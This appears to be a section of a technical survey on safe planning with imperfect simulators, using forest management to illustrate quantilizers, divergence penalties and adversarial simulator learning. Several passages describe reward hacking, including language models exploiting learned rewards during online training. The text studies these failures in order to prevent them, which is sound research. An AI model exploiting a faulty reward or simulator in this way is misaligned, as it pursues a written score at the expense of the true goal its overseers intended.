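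Averaging over the possible models and assuming the worst one can lead to different choices for a forest. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that policy A's collapse risk is 0.002 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 0.05, and suppose collapse is worth −200. The average risk is 0.0068, which makes A worth 10.56, more than B. A planner who assumes the worse model values A at 1.4 and chooses B. Averaging is the better rule if the 90 and 10 per cent figures are reliable, but there is little reason to trust them because they come from the same records, which contain no collapses. Benchmarks are also a poor guide to how much caution an irreversible loss deserves, because a benchmark robot that falls over can start again.

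### Training the simulator against a policy that exploits it

Planners can also improve the model in the places where a search would exploit it. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, start from the observation that a model can be 99 per cent accurate on average and still fail on one transition that a search learns to visit again and again. They set up a game between two players. One looks for the policy whose simulated and real returns differ most, and the other adjusts the model to reduce that difference:

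$$\min_{\hat M}\ \max_{\pi}\ \left| V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat M) \right|$$

Here $M$ is the real system, $\hat M$ is the simulator and $V_\pi$ is the return of policy $\pi$.

To find the damaging policy, they run an ordinary policy search in which the reward at each step is the distance between the model's prediction and what actually happens. The best policy under this reward accumulates the most model error. They prove that the largest gap between simulated and real returns, for any policy, is at most $\gamma L_v$ times the best policy's return under this reward, where $L_v$ limits how sharply a state's value can change as the state changes. This bound is least helpful near a collapse. If a forest's value drops abruptly once its volume falls below some threshold, $L_v$ is very large and the bound is very loose.

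In the first demonstration, an agent had to cross a flat area through a narrow gap in a wall, where a strong wind pushed it off course. The initial random data hardly covered the gap. The error-seeking procedure directed the next rounds of sampling there, and the final model predicted the wind correctly.

Dann and colleagues then tested their method on five simulated machines whose training data under-represented difficult conditions, such as contact with the ground or joints at their limits. Compared with standard training, the method cut prediction error in those conditions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. For a pendulum, the error in difficult conditions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, while the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, so the model became less accurate where accuracy mattered less. The comparison favors the new method because it could collect fresh samples from the difficult regions,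 while the standard model had only the original biased data.

In the third, fairer test, both methods collected a million steps of real data, and the standard method gathered its data with an ordinary reward-seeking policy. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside each finished simulator and tested them in the real task. Policies trained in their simulators came close to the best possible performance on all four tasks, while those trained in the standard simulators failed on three.

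The error-seeking policy has to act in the real system, and it deliberately seeks conditions that the model gets wrong. In a forest, this could mean cutting down the forest to test a prediction, which nobody would allow. The method is a better fit when a slow simulator can stand in for the real system. For example, the builders of the Oregon wildfire surrogate could have added full simulations wherever the surrogate was least accurate.

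### When real trials are worth their cost

A simulator that was once accurate can also go out of date. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies an operator who keeps updating a simulator with data from the policy in use. Those data contain results only for the actions the policy takes. If a shop orders ten units and sells all ten, its owner learns that ten was not too many, but not whether fifteen would have sold. However often the owner updates the simulator with such data, its estimate for the larger order stays the same. Parikh and colleagues prove that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the time the system runs.

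The comparison of strategies used a simulated fleet of 999 vending machines in nine zones over 1,024 days, with six possible order sizes. Demand shifted in some zones after the simulator was calibrated. The operator could keep the original policy, update the simulator from routine data, explore by trying unusual orders on any machine at any time, or run experiments. An experiment tried random orders on selected machines for a fixed period, and the operator set a limit in advance on its cost as estimated by the simulator.

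When unsold stock stayed saleable for several days, mistakes cost little and no strategy beat the original policy by more than about 3 per cent. When mistakes were costly and demand shifted in only two zones, updating from routine data was usually enough. The experiments were worthwhile when mistakes were costly, demand shifted in every zone and the routine data did not show the shift in the two corner zones. Their median gain over the original policy was then 72 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for routine updating, and 50 and 35 per cent for two strategies that explored.

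When nothing had changed, one exploring strategy earned 16 to 30 per cent less than the original policy, and the other earned 87 to 96 per cent less. The experiments cost about 2 per cent, close to the simulator's estimate. Parikh and colleagues also counted bankruptcies. Each strategy started with thirty days' average profit, paid a daily fee and went bankrupt after ten days in a row with a negative balance. The exploring strategies went bankrupt most often when few machines changed, and routine updating least often.

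The simulator was useful for deciding whether to run a test and estimating its cost, but not for choosing which machines to test, since random selection worked just as well.

Foresters can run similar trials by thinning or clear-cutting a few scattered stands. They could use the results to correct the simulator's growth rates, but they would learn little about collapse. The theory assumes that what happens to one machine doesn't affect the others, whereas beetles and fires spread between stands. A few felled stands are also easy to replant, so the trials wouldn't show whether a company could replant a whole forest.

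### Returning control to a known policy

A planner can stay close to a *reference policy*, a way of acting that people already consider acceptable, instead of estimating model error or collecting more data. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) uses a reference policy as a fallback. The program first records example states and the actions the reference policy takes in them. A new state counts as known if it lies within a distance $\theta$ of a stored one. In known states, the program takes the stored action plus a little random noise, which lets it discover improvements. In unknown states, the reference policy takes over until the system returns to a known one.

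One of the four tests was SIMBA, a business simulator that universities use to train managers. The program ran a company against five hand-written competitors, setting ten quantities, such as the selling price and the advertising budget, in each of 52 rounds. A company went bankrupt if it lost more than 10 per cent of its net assets. The reference policy earned an average of €5.24 million per game, and the program's initial imitation of it earned €4.02 million.

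The amount of noise determined how much risk the program took. The three lowest settings produced no bankruptcies but only modest profits. A setting ten times higher than the safest useful one gave the highest profits of any method tested, with a few bankruptcies. Another tenfold increase led to more bankruptcies and lower profits. The fallback doesn't require a penalty for bankruptcy, but whoever chooses the noise level still has to decide how many bankruptcies are acceptable.

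The results also depend on the reference policy. In a test with a simulated helicopter, García and Fernández started the program from policies of different quality. When the starting policy crashed occasionally, the program still learned to fly almost as well as possible, but it crashed more while learning. When the starting policy crashed nearly every time, the program improved somewhat and then stopped improving. In a parking task, they tripled the random disturbance to the car's controls after the program had learned which states were known. The car then kept hitting the wall, even though the program was adding no noise of its own.

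This method is safe only if every dangerous state is unknown to the program. That holds for a helicopter, which either flies or crashes, but not for a company that slowly overcuts its forest, because each year's state looks much like the last. The program would store all of these states as known, so the fallback would never take over.

### Quantilizers

In 2016, the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, a program that limits harm without needing an estimate of model error. It starts from a reference distribution, which assigns a probability to each plan that people might ordinarily adopt. It scores the plans, keeps the best-scoring ones that together make up a fraction $q$ of the total probability, and picks one of these at random, weighted by their original probabilities.

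Let $P$ be the reference distribution and $Q$ the quantilizer's. Restricting the choice to a fraction $q$ can multiply any plan's probability by at most $1/q$. For any harm $h$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$Q(\pi) \le \frac{P(\pi)}{q} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_Q[h] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_P[h]$$

Suppose the reference distribution gives equal probability to 10,000 plans that foresters would consider, and ten of them would destroy the forest although the simulator predicts huge profits. An ordinary search is certain to pick one of the ten if they have the highest scores. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ picks at random from the 1,000 highest-scoring plans. Even if all ten are among them, the chance of picking one is 1 per cent, ten times the 0.1 per cent chance under the reference distribution.

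The inequality holds for every measure of harm, so nobody has to specify how bad a destroyed forest is. It also holds whether the high score comes from a faulty forecast or a faulty reward. People who are content with the risks of current practice only have to decide how many times greater a risk they would accept.

The drawback of a quantilizer is that it limits improvement. If the scores of ordinary plans follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, a quantilizer averages 11.8 with $q = 0.1$ and 12.7 with $q = 0.01$. Lowering $q$ from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 0.9 to the average score but allows ten times as much harm. Most of the benefit comes from mild selection, at least when scores are spread like this.

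A planner has to apply the rule to whole plans. If it instead quantilizes each year's action separately with $q = 0.5$, the probability of a particular fifty-year history can rise by a factor of up to $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, which makes the guarantee too weak to be useful.

### Penalties for departing from a reference policy

A more common approach subtracts a penalty that grows with the difference between the new policy and the reference policy $\pi_0$:

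$$J(\pi) - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

$D$ is usually the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average log ratio of the two policies' probabilities, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method in the third column of the benchmark table works this way. When the choice is between whole plans, the best policy's probability for each plan is the reference probability times $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the plan's return, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

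Suppose the reference policy fells the whole forest with probability 0.001 and otherwise manages it normally. A faulty reward gives felling a return of 40 and normal management 10. The new policy then fells the forest 2 per cent of the time with $\beta = 10$ and 96 per cent of the time with $\beta = 3$. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would fell it at most 1 per cent of the time, however large the mistaken return. The divergence penalty gives no such guarantee, because a sufficiently inflated reward can outweigh it.

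Small differences in yearly actions can also produce a very different forest over time. If the reference policy cuts each untouched cell with probability 0.01 a year and the new policy does so with probability 0.02, the yearly divergence for a cell is only about 0.004. After fifty years, the reference policy leaves 61 per cent of the cells untouched and the new policy 36 per cent. A penalty on the states that each policy visits would clearly reflect this difference, whereas a penalty on actions changes very little each year.

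*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that a stronger pull towards the reference policy is not always safer. It studies language models trained first on fixed data and then online. More conservative training in the first stage led to more exploitation of the reward in the second, when the models produced answers unlike those the reward had been trained on. A forest planner who relaxes the penalty after a cautious start could have a similar problem.

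### A correlation that breaks under optimisation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan offer an explanation of why staying close to the reference policy helps. A written reward is usually a fair guide to the true one in the states people normally see. They express this as a correlation $r$ between the two rewards, measured over the states and actions the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the written reward lowers the true reward below its level under the reference policy, despite that correlation.

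For example, timber revenue and good management may go together in every year on record, because companies that neglected their forests had little to sell. If a search finds a plan to fell every tree, that plan earns more revenue than any company ever did, but the correlation in the records no longer holds.

Their theorem gives a minimum for the true improvement. Let $\Delta_{\text{written}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be the improvements over the reference policy, each in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Then

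$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left[\Delta_{\text{written}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right]$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how much the new policy's mix of states and actions differs from the reference policy's. The argument splits the written reward into a part that moves with the true reward and a remainder that doesn't. The square root is the most that a search could gain from the remainder alone.

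With $r = 0.8$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, a written improvement of 0.9 guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.375. If the search moves further from the reference policy, to $\chi^2 = 4$, and the written improvement rises only to 1.0, the guaranteed minimum is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. If the new policy enters a state the reference policy never visits, $\chi^2$ is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

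The theorem supports penalizing the $\chi^2$ divergence between the states and actions that the policies visit, instead of the usual penalty on differences between their actions. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties in four realistic settings, including training language models on human preferences, and found that the one based on visited states prevented reward hacking better.

This account suits modellers who can score ordinary years but not disasters, as long as the reference policy never leads to a disaster. Suppose the written and true rewards agree perfectly in ordinary histories, where returns have a standard deviation of 2. If one history in a thousand instead ends in a collapse with a true return of −1000 but an ordinary written return of 10, the correlation drops from 1 to about 0.06. So if collapse is possible under current practice, even rarely, a planner can't calculate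 $r$ without deciding how bad collapse is.

### When past practice is a poor guide

All these methods treat familiarity as a sign of safety, so they exclude good policies along with bad ones if nobody has tried anything similar. In the Oregon wildfire simulator, for example, the favoured policy let most fires burn, while real managers put out nearly all of them. If the reference policy suppresses each fire with probability 0.98, the chance that it lets twenty fires in a row burn is about $10^{-34}$. A quantilizer would almost never select such a plan, and a divergence penalty would heavily reduce its score. A model learned from records of suppressed fires would also have little data on what happens after a large one, so a penalty for model error would count against the plan too.

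Rejecting the plan may be right, given how much the wildfire reward left out. But the methods would reject it just as strongly if the simulator were right and the managers were wrong.

The opposite failure is a reference policy that itself leads to collapse. In Crowley and Poole's forest, the unsustainable harvest of 100,000 cubic metres a year met its target for fifty years. A planner who used that harvest as the reference would penalise the reduction the forest needed, and decades of met targets would seem to support the decision. A quantilizer's guarantee would not prevent this if current practice had a 30 per cent chance of ending in collapse, because a limit of ten times that risk is above 100 per cent and excludes no policy.

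Planners can reduce both problems by choosing the reference deliberately instead of copying the latest practice. They could leave out companies whose forests declined, or include plans from regions that manage fire differently. This again requires them to judge which outcomes are acceptable, but that is easier than assigning a reward to collapse.

They can also move in stages by adopting a slightly different policy, watching the results for some years and then using it as the new reference. The search can go further with each stage, but the permitted harm also multiplies. Three rounds of quantilizing with $q = 0.1$ can raise an original risk of 0.001 to 1, which leaves no guarantee unless people check the forest between rounds. To catch a slow collapse, those checks would have to measure the standing trees as well as the harvest.
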